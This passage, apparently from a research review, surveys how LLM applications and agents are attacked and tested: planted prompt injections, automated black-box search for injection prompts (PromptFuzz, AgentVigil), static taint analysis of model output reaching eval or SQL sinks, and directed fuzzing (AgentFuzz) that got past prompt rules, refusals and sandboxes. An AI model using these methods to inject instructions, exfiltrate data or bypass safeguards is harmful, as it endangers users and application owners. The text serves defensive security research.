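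The test for a successful attack differed between scenarios. For the blind request, the researchers checked a server log, which directly shows whether the request was made. In the others, a trial counted only if the model called the tool and also repeated the resulting data to the user. That makes sense for stolen records, which are useless to the attacker until they appear in the reply. It is too strict for deleting a user, because the deletion takes effect whether or not the model mentions it, so those counts could miss successful attacks. Although the blind request had the easier test, it succeeded less often with Qwen and DeepSeek. One possible reason is the shared conversation, since a model that has just received an empty response may be less likely to fetch the same address again.

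The attack on Llama succeeded six times under the original prompt and ten times under the hardened one. For the hardened version, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also added text to the planted review to get around the new restriction, so the experiment can't show whether the hardening amplified the attack, as they conclude, or the added text made it more effective. It does show that a list of permitted addresses in the prompt failed to restrain this model. If the fetching code had enforced the list, the assistant could not have reached the private records, however the review was worded.

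TicketOracle illustrates the claim that the model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw instead of creating one, but it can't test that claim because the researchers deliberately left the address checks out of the tool. The real vulnerabilities in LiLCVE, most of which have familiar labels such as code or SQL injection, are better evidence. The claim also depends on what counts as an existing flaw. Few developers would let anonymous visitors submit whole SQL queries to a database. The job marketplace has a component that runs such queries, but only because the application uses a model to write them.

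### Searching when only the responses are visible

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian wrote their attacks in advance, while other researchers have searched for attacks automatically. A black-box search uses only the responses, with no information from inside the model or the application.

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, tested on data from TensorTrust, an online game in which players write defensive prompts and try to break each other's. The search begins with 80 seed prompts written by people. In a preparation stage, it mutates each prompt in five ways (shortening, expanding, rephrasing, combining two prompts, and writing a similar one) and tries the results on 50 practice defences. It keeps the most productive seeds and the most successful mutations as examples. It then uses most of its budget in a second stage, against 150 new defences. To save queries,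 the search abandons a prompt once it can no longer reach half the best success rate so far.

With GPT-3.5 as the target, the best prompt found by the search defeated 65% of the defences guarding a secret code, compared with 21% for the best of the 80 original prompts. In the other task, making the model write "Access Granted", the figures were 75% and 18%. Each search used up to 150,000 queries and cost about $30. Together, the original prompts had already defeated 75% of the defences in the first task and 80% in the second, so the search added more by finding single prompts that worked against many defences than by defeating defences that none of the original prompts could.

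PromptFuzz's oracle checks only whether the model's output contains the secret code or the phrase. This check would match the effect exactly in a real program that unlocked a door whenever it read "Access Granted". But if the program needed a valid tool call or a working SQL query, a model that wrote the right phrase might still do no damage.

AgentVigil applies the same idea to agents that read planted content, and it checks effects. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, assume that the attacker can use the agent like any other customer, plant text in something it reads, and see only whether the attack worked. An attacker who wants the agent to forward private data can, for instance, check whether it arrived in their own inbox. (An earlier version of the paper, *AGENTFUZZER* (2025), describes the same tool under another name.)

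This yes-or-no signal gives a search little guidance at first, since nearly every early attempt may fail. AgentVigil therefore starts from templates that have worked elsewhere, with gaps for the user's task and the attacker's goal. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, then mutates them in the same five ways as PromptFuzz. AgentVigil tests each new version on a sample of tasks and scores it by a weighted sum of its success rate and a bonus for succeeding at tasks where all earlier versions failed. Without the bonus, the search could keep refining a prompt that works on the same few easy tasks.

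The search also has to choose which seed to mutate next. AgentVigil keeps a family tree that records which prompt came from which, and uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method for dividing effort between the branches of a tree. Its selection rule adapts a formula called UCB1, which in its usual form gives seed i the value

sᵢ + c√(ln N / nᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the seed's score, nᵢ is the number of times the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits, and c sets how much the search favours seeds it has rarely visited. Suppose c is 1, seed A has a score of 0.5 after 20 visits, and seed B has a score of 0.3 after two. A's value is about 0.89 and B's is about 1.54, so the search tries B. If B still scores 0.3 after 20 visits, its value falls to 0.73 while A's is 0.93, and the search goes back to A. Each visit to a prompt also counts as a visit to its ancestors, so the search gradually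 becomes less likely to choose seeds from a heavily explored family.

### How much the search adds

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates services such as email, calendars and cloud storage, and checks their state to determine whether the attacker's task succeeded. VWA-adv tests agents that browse websites, including shops. Some attacks are meant to make the agent take an action, such as adding an item to the cart, and others to mislead it about what it sees, such as an object's colour.

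On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of tasks. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded on 63% before any search, and ten rounds of search raised this to 71%. On VWA-adv with GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 36%, 54% and 70%. The paper describes the overall gain as nearly double. Better templates accounted for about three quarters of the gain on AgentDojo and half of it on VWA-adv. The search's scoring and selection also helped, since progress was much slower when the researchers replaced them with random choice. When the search started from the handwritten attacks, progress stalled after about four rounds.

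They then took the five best prompts from each search and tried them on new tasks and other models.

| Benchmark | Model | Handwritten attacks | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini (search target) | 34% | 65% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| AgentDojo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o (search target) | 44% | 59% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
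| VWA-adv | Gemini 2 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| VWA-adv | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The prompts worked well on new tasks with the same model, but less consistently on other models. They did worse than the handwritten attacks against Claude on both benchmarks and against GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Reusing old prompts after switching models could therefore make the new model look safer than it is. The AgentDojo rates count a task as successfully attacked if any selected prompt works, so an attacker who can plant only one prompt should expect a lower rate.

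One of the tested defences repeats the user's instructions after every tool call. It reduced the success rate of AgentVigil's existing prompts from 71% to 12%, below the 21% for the handwritten attacks. But when the researchers ran a new search with the defence switched on, the success rate was 74%. A developer who tested the defence only with the existing prompts would have thought it stopped most attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as common, with many defences looking effective at first but later proving much weaker against more varied attacks and data.

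AgentVigil is now one of several black-box search methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) lists others that train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and reports that black-box search outperformed a well-known method that uses the target model's internal gradients on AgentDojo. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore offer less protection than developers hope. An application's source code is a different kind of inside information, since a search can use it to measure how close an input came to triggering a dangerous operation.

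### Simple attacks and real applications

A reassessment of prompt injection in the Findings of ACL 2026 found that real applications were more vulnerable than research settings, and that simple instructions worked better than complex ones. If these findings hold generally, the experiments above may understate the danger, and elaborate searches may be less necessary than they seem.

The evidence on whether simpler attacks work better is mixed. After reading the prompts, Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to simpler attacks, which would explain why the handwritten ones did better. Pedro and colleagues found that complex prompts often produced errors instead of successful attacks on the weaker models of 2023. However, only complex prompts worked on GPT-4, and the simplest techniques failed on the newer models that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested. The best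 length and complexity probably depend on the model, so it makes sense for a search to include both shortening and expanding among its mutations, and to keep its simplest seeds.

Whether real applications are more vulnerable than test applications depends on how researchers built the test applications. None of the five real applications that Pedro and colleagues tested had rules in its prompt against reading other users' data, while the job marketplace had such rules in some tests. In that respect, the real applications were easier targets. But Dataherald blocks queries that change data, which made it safer than the marketplace, and TicketOracle is more exposed than a careful developer's site would be because its tool fetches any address it receives. The test in AgentVigil that came closest to a real deployment used a local copy of a shop built on widely used software, where a planted review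 sent the agent to addresses the attacker chose. The attack can therefore work outside the benchmarks, but the paper gives no success rate to compare with the benchmark results.

Benchmark tasks can also be unrealistic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that many defences and benchmarks overlook tasks in which the agent has to rely on what it finds while working. Suppose a user asks an assistant to follow the steps in a colleague's email. A defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction in an email would score perfectly on a benchmark without such tasks, but it would prevent the assistant from doing this one. If the developer then relaxes the defence so that the assistant can follow the steps, the benchmark score no longer describes the application people use.

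## Static analysis of where model output can go

All the experiments so far needed a running application, which someone had to install, connect to a model and attack. Static analysis looks for flaws in a program's code without running it, so one tool can cover thousands of projects. It finds only candidate flaws, places where the model's output could reach a dangerous operation if the model wrote the wrong thing.

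The analyst marks each model call as a source, lists the functions that count as sinks, and has a tool look for paths between them. The attacker's text enters the program earlier, through the message box or a fetched page, but the model's return value is a convenient place to start because the developer can't fully control it.

In simplified form, the core of the bill assistant might look like this:

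```python
reply = model(template.format(question=question))
request = json.loads(reply)
result = tools[request["name"]](request["argument"])
```

The first line sends the prompt, the second parses the model's request, and the third looks up the tool by name and passes it the argument. If the tool is `calculate`, the argument ends up in `eval`.

### Where the trace breaks

A person who knows the application can quickly trace the path from `reply` to `eval`. A tool that follows function calls by name can't trace it past the third line, because that line doesn't name `calculate` and the model's output determines which function runs. The tool can assume that any function in `tools` might run, which keeps the real path but adds others that may never occur.

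Frameworks make the path from model output to execution even harder to see. A developer who wants LangChain to answer questions about a table calls `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which returns an object that queries the model. That object later runs the model's code with `exec`, inside a method called `_run` that the developer's own code never mentions. Python programs can also import a module or call a function whose name is a string built at runtime.

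When a static analysis can't read a function's code, it normally relies on a data-flow summary, a short statement of which inputs affect the result. For a function that joins two strings, the summary is that both strings reach the output. Nobody can write a fixed summary for a model call, because which inputs affect the output depends on the prompt and on what the model does with it. The analyst can assume that no input affects the output, which hides every failure that passes through the model, or that every input does, which creates false alarms.

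### LLMSmith: working back from the sink

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMSmith, the first tool of this kind. It checks for remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. LLMSmith examines frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex because a flaw in a framework can affect every application built on it.

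LLMSmith starts at a sink, such as `exec`, `eval` or `subprocess.run`, and searches the framework's files for that name. It builds a call graph, a map of which function calls which, for the matching files only. It then searches for the name of each caller and repeats the process until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. This saves a lot of work. LLMSmith finished all 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, whereas PyCG, the general call-graph tool it builds on, had produced nothing for LangChain's about 1,600 files after 24 hours when run on its own.

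LLMSmith gets past hidden calls like `_run` by looking up the method's parent and child classes, finding where the framework creates an object of one of them, and continuing from there. These rules handled six of the eight hidden calls the team counted.

A chain of calls shows that one function can lead to another, but not that the attacker's text reaches the last one. To save time, LLMSmith skips the data-flow analysis that would check this, so the researchers checked all 51 chains by hand and found that 44 could run an attacker's code. The other seven chains failed for several reasons, including sinks whose arguments an attacker couldn't influence. Auto-GPT runs generated Python in a container isolated from the host machine, and neither of its two chains produced a vulnerability.

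Over about a year, the number of reported vulnerabilities grew from 13 in six frameworks in the first version of *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023), to 15 in eight in the slides for the Black Hat talk *llm4shell* (2024), to 20 in 11 in the paper's final version. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Checking 51 chains by hand is manageable, but checking thousands of separate applications this way would be very slow.

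### TaintP2X: following the data

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, ICSE, April 2026) traces data as well as calls and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, for most of the checking. "P2X" stands for "prompt-to-anything", because the tool looks for many kinds of sink.

Two of the researchers independently listed functions that call a model, then merged their lists. The combined list has 49 interfaces from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 48 from gateways, which are libraries like LangChain and LiteLLM that pass requests on to providers. TaintP2X finds these functions by parsing the code, so it recognises them even when a developer has imported them under other names.

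Many developers write their own wrapper around the provider's function, perhaps to add logging or retries. TaintP2X extracts the function or class that contains a known model call and asks DeepSeek whether that code passes on the model's output. If so, TaintP2X treats the wrapper as a source too.

The sinks are 236 functions that run code or commands, open files, query databases or make network requests, among other things. Pysa, an existing analysis tool, traces the data forwards from the sources, marking any function that returns model output as a new source, and backwards from the sinks, marking any function that passes its own arguments to a sink. Where the two sets of marked functions overlap, TaintP2X checks whether an unbroken path connects a source to a sink.

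DeepSeek then helps to discard two kinds of path:

- **Fixed prompts.** If the developer wrote every word of the prompt in advance, a user has no way to influence it.
- **Sanitised data.** If code on the path checks or cleans the output well enough, the sink should be safe. DeepSeek goes through the path one function at a time to judge this.

Both judgements can be wrong. TaintP2X treats any function parameter as something a user could control, even if only the developer's own code calls the function. Conversely, a fixed prompt may be unsafe if the provider searches the web while answering, because a planted page could influence the output without passing through the application's code.

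Sanitisers are hard to judge because many look adequate. AnyNode, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI, has a model write Python and checks the code against a list of forbidden functions before running it. The list left out other ways to open a file, and the researchers got the generated code to create a marker file. The coding tool gpt-engineer restricted the model to one folder, but it checked each file path before working out where the path led, so the researchers were able to create a marker file outside the folder. A static analysis tool that discarded every data flow with a check on it would have missed both flaws.

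TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, or 77%. With so few cases, the underlying detection rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 88%, and published flaws may be easier to find than unpublished ones.

### What 101 paths and seven confirmations mean

He and colleagues then collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model call and a sink, and scanned the 4,772 that had at least 50 stars. They report 101 paths in 75 projects. Of these, 74 lead to running code or commands, 15 to files, nine to network requests, two to email attachments and one to an SQL query. The SQL count may be low partly because the tool misses some SQL flaws, since it had found only four of the seven known ones.

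The researchers submitted 40 issues to developers, who confirmed seven and had fixed five by the time of publication. False alarms don't explain most of the gap between the 101 paths and the seven confirmations. The team submitted only the paths it was most confident about. It held back others because an advisory or the documentation already covered them, the impact was low, or the code was a test or a demonstration. A path that an existing advisory covers is a success for the tool, though it can't add to the confirmations.

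For each of the 33 unconfirmed issues, the maintainer may have rejected the report, never read it, or decided that the program is meant to run the model's code.

A separate test of TaintP2X's components gives a better idea of its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. The tool initially had 263 candidates, of which the researchers judged 95 (36%) to be real. After DeepSeek discarded some, 114 remained, of which 78 (68%) were judged real. At the same precision, about 69 of the 101 paths would be real, but this is only a rough guide because the test seems to count in different units from the scan.

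Discarding paths removed 132 false alarms but also reduced the number of real flaws reported from 95 to 78. The paper lists only four missed flaws for the full tool, which doesn't fit with a drop of 17. A developer with time to read all 263 reports might therefore prefer the longer list.

Some of the remaining false alarms came from functions that resembled a model call, or from checks that happen only at runtime. Others involved `subprocess.Popen` with its shell option off, which the paper treats as not exploitable. Turning the shell off blocks attacks that depend on the shell, but it doesn't help if the model's output decides which program to run.

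The scan has gaps that checking cannot fill. TaintP2X analyzes only Python code, and it has difficulty with functions and modules chosen at run time. It also relies on a list of library functions, so it would miss a dangerous function that a company wrote itself, such as `issue_refund`. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents a newer tool, AgentSecGraph, which adds information about a sensitive operation's security context and its dependencies within an agent.

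### False alarms at the model call

TaintP2X starts from the model's output and checks only whether a user could influence the prompt, not which values in the prompt affect the output. Suppose the bill assistant's template has gaps for the customer's question, the customer's name and the latest email from a supplier, and the customer asks what twelve payments of 84.50 come to.

| Value in the prompt | Effect on "12 * 84.50" | Report if all output is tainted |
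|---|---|---|
| Customer's question | Supplies both numbers | Path to `eval` (correct) |
| Customer's name | None | Path to `eval` (false alarm) |
| Supplier's email | None | Path to `eval` (false alarm) |

An analysis that assumes everything gets through reports three paths for this call, two of them false. In an application with dozens of model calls, a developer could waste a lot of time checking false paths.

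Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) set out to write the missing data-flow summary for model calls in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*. They have revised the paper since March 2026 and now call the method PRISM. It divides the five degrees of survival from the first section, which range from word-for-word copying to no trace, into 25 labels, such as "Translation" and "Binary Decision". Four labels mean that the value had no effect on the output: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. If a value has only these labels, PRISM treats it as blocked.

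To get examples, the researchers took real Python files, had a model fill the gaps in each prompt with plausible values, and generated the outputs. Three models from different companies then labelled 8,119 pairs of an inserted value and an output, and a label counted if at least two models agreed. Only 7% of the values were fully blocked.

The researchers tested PRISM on 353 pairs of an inserted value and a sink. Three human reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the value could get content to the sink, and concluded that the attacker could for 110 pairs. The table gives precision, recall (the share of real flows that a method reports) and F1, which combines precision and recall into one score.

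| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume everything gets through | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model directly (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

These percentages imply that PRISM missed seven real flows and raised 39 false alarms, although the paper's text gives 17 of each. The earlier version reported an F1 of 92.3%, also on 353 pairs, so the result seems to depend quite heavily on how labelling and checking were done.

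The labels probably account for only a small part of the improvement. PRISM first discards the blocked values, then asks a model whether the code carries the output to the sink. It correctly rejected about 204 combinations. Only 30 of the 353 combinations had the label "Ignored", by far the most common of the four blocking labels, so most of the rejections must have come from the second step. Splitting the problem in two evidently helps, since a model that had to answer both parts at once did much worse.

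The labels may be more useful for deciding which reports to read first. The attacker's content could reach the sink in 52 of the 61 cases where the output included program code, and in none of the 11 where the output was a general summary.

### Sightline: reading the model's attention

PRISM's method uses other models to label a call. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (November 2026), whose team overlaps with PRISM's, report that each labelling model takes about 13 seconds and costs about four cents per value. Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds because it runs an open model once over a recorded prompt and output and examines the model's internal attention.

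Attention is the mechanism by which most LLMs bring information from earlier text into the word they are producing. A model has many attention "heads", each with its own weights. If a(t, i) is the weight that one head gives to piece i of the text while producing piece t of the output, then that head's reading of an inserted value S is

m(t, S) = Σ a(t, i), summed over every i in S

The researchers proved that, in the standard design, a small change to a value can affect the output only through attention that reads it. But a model also reads text that it doesn't use. In one of their examples, the model read both a query and a delimiter (text that separates parts of a prompt), but only the query affected its answer. Sightline therefore trains a simple classifier on labelled calls to learn which patterns of reading indicate that the model used the text. The classifier scored the query at +5.7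 and the delimiter at −6.7.

The last step is to choose the score below which Sightline discards a value. The researchers draw one true flow from each of n families of repositories (a repository and its copies) and sort the scores. To miss at most a share α of true flows, they set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

With 1,000 families and α at 1%, k is 10. If a new flow comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001.

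On call sites from 2,103 families that the classifier had never seen, 12% to 14% of the inserted values didn't reach the output. Sightline discarded 44% to 66% of these values, depending on the model, and missed about 1% of the true flows. The best competing method on each model discarded 22% to 38% of them.

About 13 of every 100 inserted values have no effect on the output, so an analysis that assumes they all do is right about 87. Sightline would remove six to nine of the 13 false flows, and would also wrongly remove roughly one true flow. This reduction is useful, but the figures suggest that TaintP2X's simpler assumption causes fairly few errors at the model call, and that most false alarms arise in the surrounding code.

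The figure of 12% to 14% comes from four small open models, while PRISM's 7% comes from outputs of the much larger GPT-5.2. The difference may arise because larger models use more of what they receive, but the two studies also used different repositories. Commercial models don't expose their internals, so Sightline runs an open model on the commercial model's prompt and output instead. This worked about as well as using the original model's own attention, but the test used the four small models in place of commercial ones.

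### Ordinary values and hostile ones

Both studies count a value as reaching the output if it affects the output at all, even if all that remains of it is a rating. This is a much weaker condition than reaching the output in a form that does damage.

A more serious problem is that a value with no effect on the output in these tests may still affect it in an attack. The researchers had models fill in plausible, ordinary values, which an attacker would not supply. In the bill assistant, the supplier's email had no effect on the sum. If the next email contains an instruction to the assistant, the model might follow it, and a developer who had crossed the email off the list of sources would have left the attacker's path out of the analysis.

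PRISM's data contain a hint of this. The reviewers had to imagine an attacker in full control of the value, and they decided that content could still reach the sink in four of the 30 cases labelled "Ignored". Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can pay almost no attention to a value and yet change its answer completely when that value changes. The 1% guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

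The evidence for Sightline is stronger when it examines the attack itself. The researchers replayed recorded AgentDojo runs in which an agent had read planted instructions, and used Sightline to mark tool calls as influenced by untrusted text. A rule that blocked marked calls with side effects stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. By the usual calculation, the true miss rate on similar attacks could still be as high as about 8%, and nobody had designed these attacks to fool Sightline.

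*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, another tool for recorded runs. It distinguishes between content that the model passes along and influence over what the agent does. The distinction matters when a planted review leads an agent to delete a user, because the deletion request may contain none of the review's words.

### From a path to a working attack

A static analysis can show that model output can reach `eval` in thousands of projects, including ones that are hard to install and test, but not that a real model will write the harmful expression. LLMSmith's researchers then tested 51 applications that they suspected of using vulnerable framework functions, and successfully attacked 17. The other 34 may have had a model that refused, an isolated environment or no vulnerable function, and a more persistent attacker might have succeeded against some of them.

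Whether a flaw can be exploited can depend on the model alone. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce each of the OpenClaw assistant's fixed prompt-injection flaws on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked, and the researchers attribute the failure of the rest to better safety training. The vulnerable code was the same, so a static tool would have reported the same paths with either generation of models.

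Static analysis doesn't depend on which model the application uses. This can be an advantage, because a path from model output to `eval` stays in the code until a developer removes it. The developer can fix the path without knowing which models would have produced output that exploits it. But someone with 101 paths to examine and time for only ten needs to find out which ones an attacker could use, and that requires running the application.

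## Fuzzing a running application towards dangerous operations

An application may have dozens of tools, and random messages could take a very long time to reach one particular `eval` call. In directed fuzzing, the tester picks one operation in the code and steers the search towards it. This usually requires greybox fuzzing, which, unlike black-box search, lets the tester see part of what happens inside the program, such as which functions ran.

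*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, the first directed greybox fuzzer for taint-style flaws in LLM agents. Its team shares no members with LLMSmith's. AgentFuzz needs the application's source code and a web address that accepts prompts. Developers can therefore use it on their own software and attackers can use it on open-source software, but neither can use it on someone else's closed commercial service.

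Fuzzers for ordinary software often measure progress by how many branches of the code have run. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriGrey* that this works poorly for agents, because most of an agent's behaviour comes from the model and not the code around it. Their fuzzer tracks the sequence of tool calls instead. AgentFuzz measures how close each prompt came to the chosen sink.

### One search for each sink

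AgentFuzz works through these steps:

1. **Find the sinks.** It searches the code for functions on a fixed list. They run code or system commands, fetch web addresses, render templates or query databases. Each place where the code calls one of them is a sink call site, and each site gets its own search.
2. **Extract the call chains.** From the sink, it traces back through the functions that call it until it finds no more callers, and notes their names. For the bill assistant, the chain would be `calculate` → `eval`.
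3. **Write a seed for each chain.** A model, GPT-4o, infers from the names what the component does and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use it.
4. **Run the seeds.** AgentFuzz sends each request to the application and records which functions run.
5. **Score and choose.** It scores every prompt tried so far and picks the best.
6. **Mutate.** It changes the chosen prompt, runs the new version and adds it to the pool.
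7. **Check the oracle.** If the prompt has triggered the flaw, the search for that site ends. Otherwise AgentFuzz goes back to step 5, until five minutes have passed.

This design partly avoids the problem that static tools have with hidden calls. In the bill assistant, a trace back from `eval` may get no further than `calculate`, but GPT-4o can infer from that name that it should ask for a calculation. When the application runs, its own model makes the hidden call by choosing the calculator. The method relies on developers giving their functions informative names, though, and GPT-4o could infer much less from a name like `process`.

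### Scoring the prompts

Each prompt in the pool gets the score

F = aS + bD − P

S is a rating from 0 to 10 for meaning. GPT-4o compares the names of the functions that ran with the names in the target chain, and gives a 10 if they match fully. D measures distance:

D = x^(−k)

Here x is the smallest number of steps in the code between any function that ran and the sink. If AgentFuzz can't find a path, it treats x as infinite and D is 0. P is a penalty that stops the search from returning to the same prompt forever:

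P = gSf + hCf

Sf is how often the search has chosen this prompt, and Cf is how often it has chosen any prompt from the same chain. In the experiments, a and b were 0.5, g was 0.2, h was 0.1 and k was 1. The table applies these values to two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning (S) | 9 | 3 |
| Distance to the sink (x) | 1 | infinite |
| Times chosen (Sf) | 1 | 0 |
| Times its chain was chosen (Cf) | 2 | 2 |
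| aS | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| bD | 0.5 | 0 |
| P | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score (F) | 4.6 | 1.3 |

Meaning and distance have equal weights, but meaning affects the score far more because S goes up to 10 and D only up to 1. Getting from ten steps away to one step away adds 0.45 to the score, slightly less than one extra point from GPT-4o does. Favoring meaning is reasonable when hidden calls make distance hard to measure, since many prompts then tie at D = 0. It also means the search depends mostly on GPT-4o's ratings of function names.

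The penalty is mild. If both prompts belong to the same chain, A's score falls by 0.3 and B's by 0.1 each time the search chooses A. A would get 17 more turns before B got one, unless a new variant scored higher than both. Those turns could take up much of a five-minute search.

### Two ways to change a prompt

The functionality mutator changes what the prompt asks for. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has two document search tools, one of which checks permissions first. Only the tool that checks permissions contains the flaw, but a plain request to search leads the agent to call the other one. The mutator gives GPT-4o the functions that ran, the target chain and earlier attempts with their scores, and GPT-4o rewrites the request to mention permissions.

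The argument mutator is for prompts that reach the right component but fail a condition in its code. Suppose the bill assistant's calculator evaluated only arguments with a certain label:

```python
def calculate(argument):
    if "sum:" in argument:
        return eval(argument.split(":")[1])
```

A request for 12 * 84.50 never reaches `eval` because the argument lacks the label "sum:", and rewording the request at random is unlikely to add it. AgentFuzz uses concolic execution, which runs the function with the real argument while recording how each variable depends on that argument. When the check for the label fails, AgentFuzz passes that condition to Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and Z3 returns an argument that contains the label.

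AgentFuzz then has to get this value into the argument through the prompt. It finds the longest piece of text shared by the prompt and the old argument, here "12 * 84.50", and replaces it in the prompt with "sum:12 * 84.50". If the model copies the new text into the tool call, the condition holds and `eval` runs. The researchers found a real flaw of this kind in the permission-checking tool of a popular agent.

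This only works if the model copies the value exactly. If the model changed "sum:12 * 84.50" back to "12 * 84.50", the solver's change would be lost. The functionality mutator avoids this problem because the model only has to interpret the request correctly. GPT-4o selects the mutator each time, based on the last condition that the prompt met, the values involved and the score.

When a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz stops mutating and replaces the part of the text that got there with a harmless marker, such as code that prints the number 1. Its oracle then uses Python's monitoring functions, not the model's reply, to check whether the marker reaches the sink as working code.

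### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agent applications, each with a web service and more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. Both the applications and the fuzzer used GPT-4o. AgentFuzz searched 828 sink call sites and reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the applications, including seven in Bisheng. Of the 34, 13 let an attacker run code, ten let an attacker make the server fetch an address the attacker chooses, five let an attacker run system commands, four affect database queries and two affect templates. The flaws had received 23 CVE numbers by publication.

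All 34 reports were correct (100% precision), largely because AgentFuzz reports a flaw only after making the marker reach the sink. But getting a marker to the sink doesn't prove that an attack would work, because a model might pass on code that prints a number but refuse to pass on code that deletes a folder.

The researchers therefore replaced the markers with harmful content and exploited all 34 flaws. In five cases they had to break out of a restricted environment for running code, and in 14 they first had to get past instructions in the prompt or the model's own refusals. All 14 were among the 20 flaws that involve code, commands or templates. The ten web-request flaws and the four SQL flaws didn't require getting past instructions or refusals, perhaps because a request to open an address or look something up seems ordinary. If that pattern holds, training a model to refuse dangerous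 requests will do more against code injection than against web-request or SQL flaws.

Many developers had relied on the model to refuse risky requests. Microsoft, for example, instructed TaskWeaver's planner to reject requests with potential security risks, whereas a conventional web application would have checked the data in code.

The whole experiment took 69 CPU hours. Each application used about 0.69 million tokens, costing no more than $6.90. The 69 hours are almost exactly what 828 five-minute searches would take, so the figure reflects the time limit more than the difficulty. The paper also reports an average of 122 minutes to find a flaw, but this is the total time divided by 34, and each search was limited to five minutes.

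The researchers later checked a sample of the sites without a reported flaw and found that 94% received data that no user could influence. If the rest were similar, about 62 of the 69 hours went to sites that no prompt could have exploited.

To see which parts of AgentFuzz matter, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Score without the rating for meaning | 27 |
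| Random choice of prompt | 26 |
| No mutation | 25 |
| Ready-made seeds instead of written ones | 19 |

The seeds made the largest difference. AgentFuzz still found 25 flaws with good seeds and no mutation, so one sensible request per call chain was enough to reach the sink in most of these applications. Better starting templates likewise accounted for half or more of AgentVigil's gain.

Scoring by distance alone found only one more flaw than choosing prompts at random. Distance is the standard guide in directed fuzzing of ordinary software, but it seems nearly useless here, presumably because so many prompts are tied at zero. These are single results on the same 20 applications, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

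### How many flaws it missed

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz had a recall of 97%, finding 34 of 35 flaws. Calculating recall requires a list of all the flaws in the 20 applications. None existed, so they built one by combining what AgentFuzz and LLMSmith had found. LLMSmith found ten flaws, all of which AgentFuzz had also found, so the two tools together account for only 34. The 35th is probably the one that turned up in the manual check. AgentFuzz's recall was bound to be high because almost every flaw on the list was one it had found.

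The manual check is better evidence. The researchers read the code at 83 randomly chosen sites where AgentFuzz had reported no flaw. Users couldn't influence the data at 78 of them, effective checks protected four, and one had a real flaw.

If each of the 34 flaws belongs to one site, AgentFuzz reported no flaw at 794 sites. One miss in 83 scales to about ten in 794, which would make recall about 78%. But an estimate based on a single miss is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is one to about 50 missed flaws, which corresponds to recall between about 41% and 97%. These figures apply only to applications running on GPT-4o and to the functions on AgentFuzz's list, which omits functions that read or write files.

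The missed flaw was in Devika, a coding assistant. Devika stores text from one message and passes it to the sink during a later exchange in the same chat, but AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) covers flaws that need several tools, which a search that tests tools one at a time would also miss.

### Why two comparisons disagree

In its own evaluation, AgentFuzz found over three times as many flaws as LLMSmith. AgentFuzz came last when He and colleagues compared both tools with their static tool, TaintP2X. The two test sets each contained 35 flaws, but the flaws were different and mostly in different software.

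| Tool | AgentFuzz's test set (35 flaws) | TaintP2X's test set (35 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 34 | 7 |
| LLMSmith | 10 | 17 |
| TaintP2X | not tested | 27 |

On AgentFuzz's test set, LLMSmith also raised 332 false alarms, so only 3% of its reports were correct. This is far below its result on frameworks, where 44 of 51 chains could run an attacker's code. The main reason is probably the difference in the kind of software tested. A framework's public functions exist to receive data from outside, but in a finished application, most sinks receive data that users can't influence. LLMSmith doesn't trace data, so it can't distinguish these sinks from dangerous ones.

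LLMSmith missed 25 flaws. Of these, 16 involved functions that weren't on its list of sinks, which contained only `eval`, `exec` and `subprocess.run`. It missed the other nine because the calls were hidden. It found ten of the 19 flaws that involved listed functions. Adding functions to the list would be easy, so the 16 misses are weak evidence about static analysis in general.

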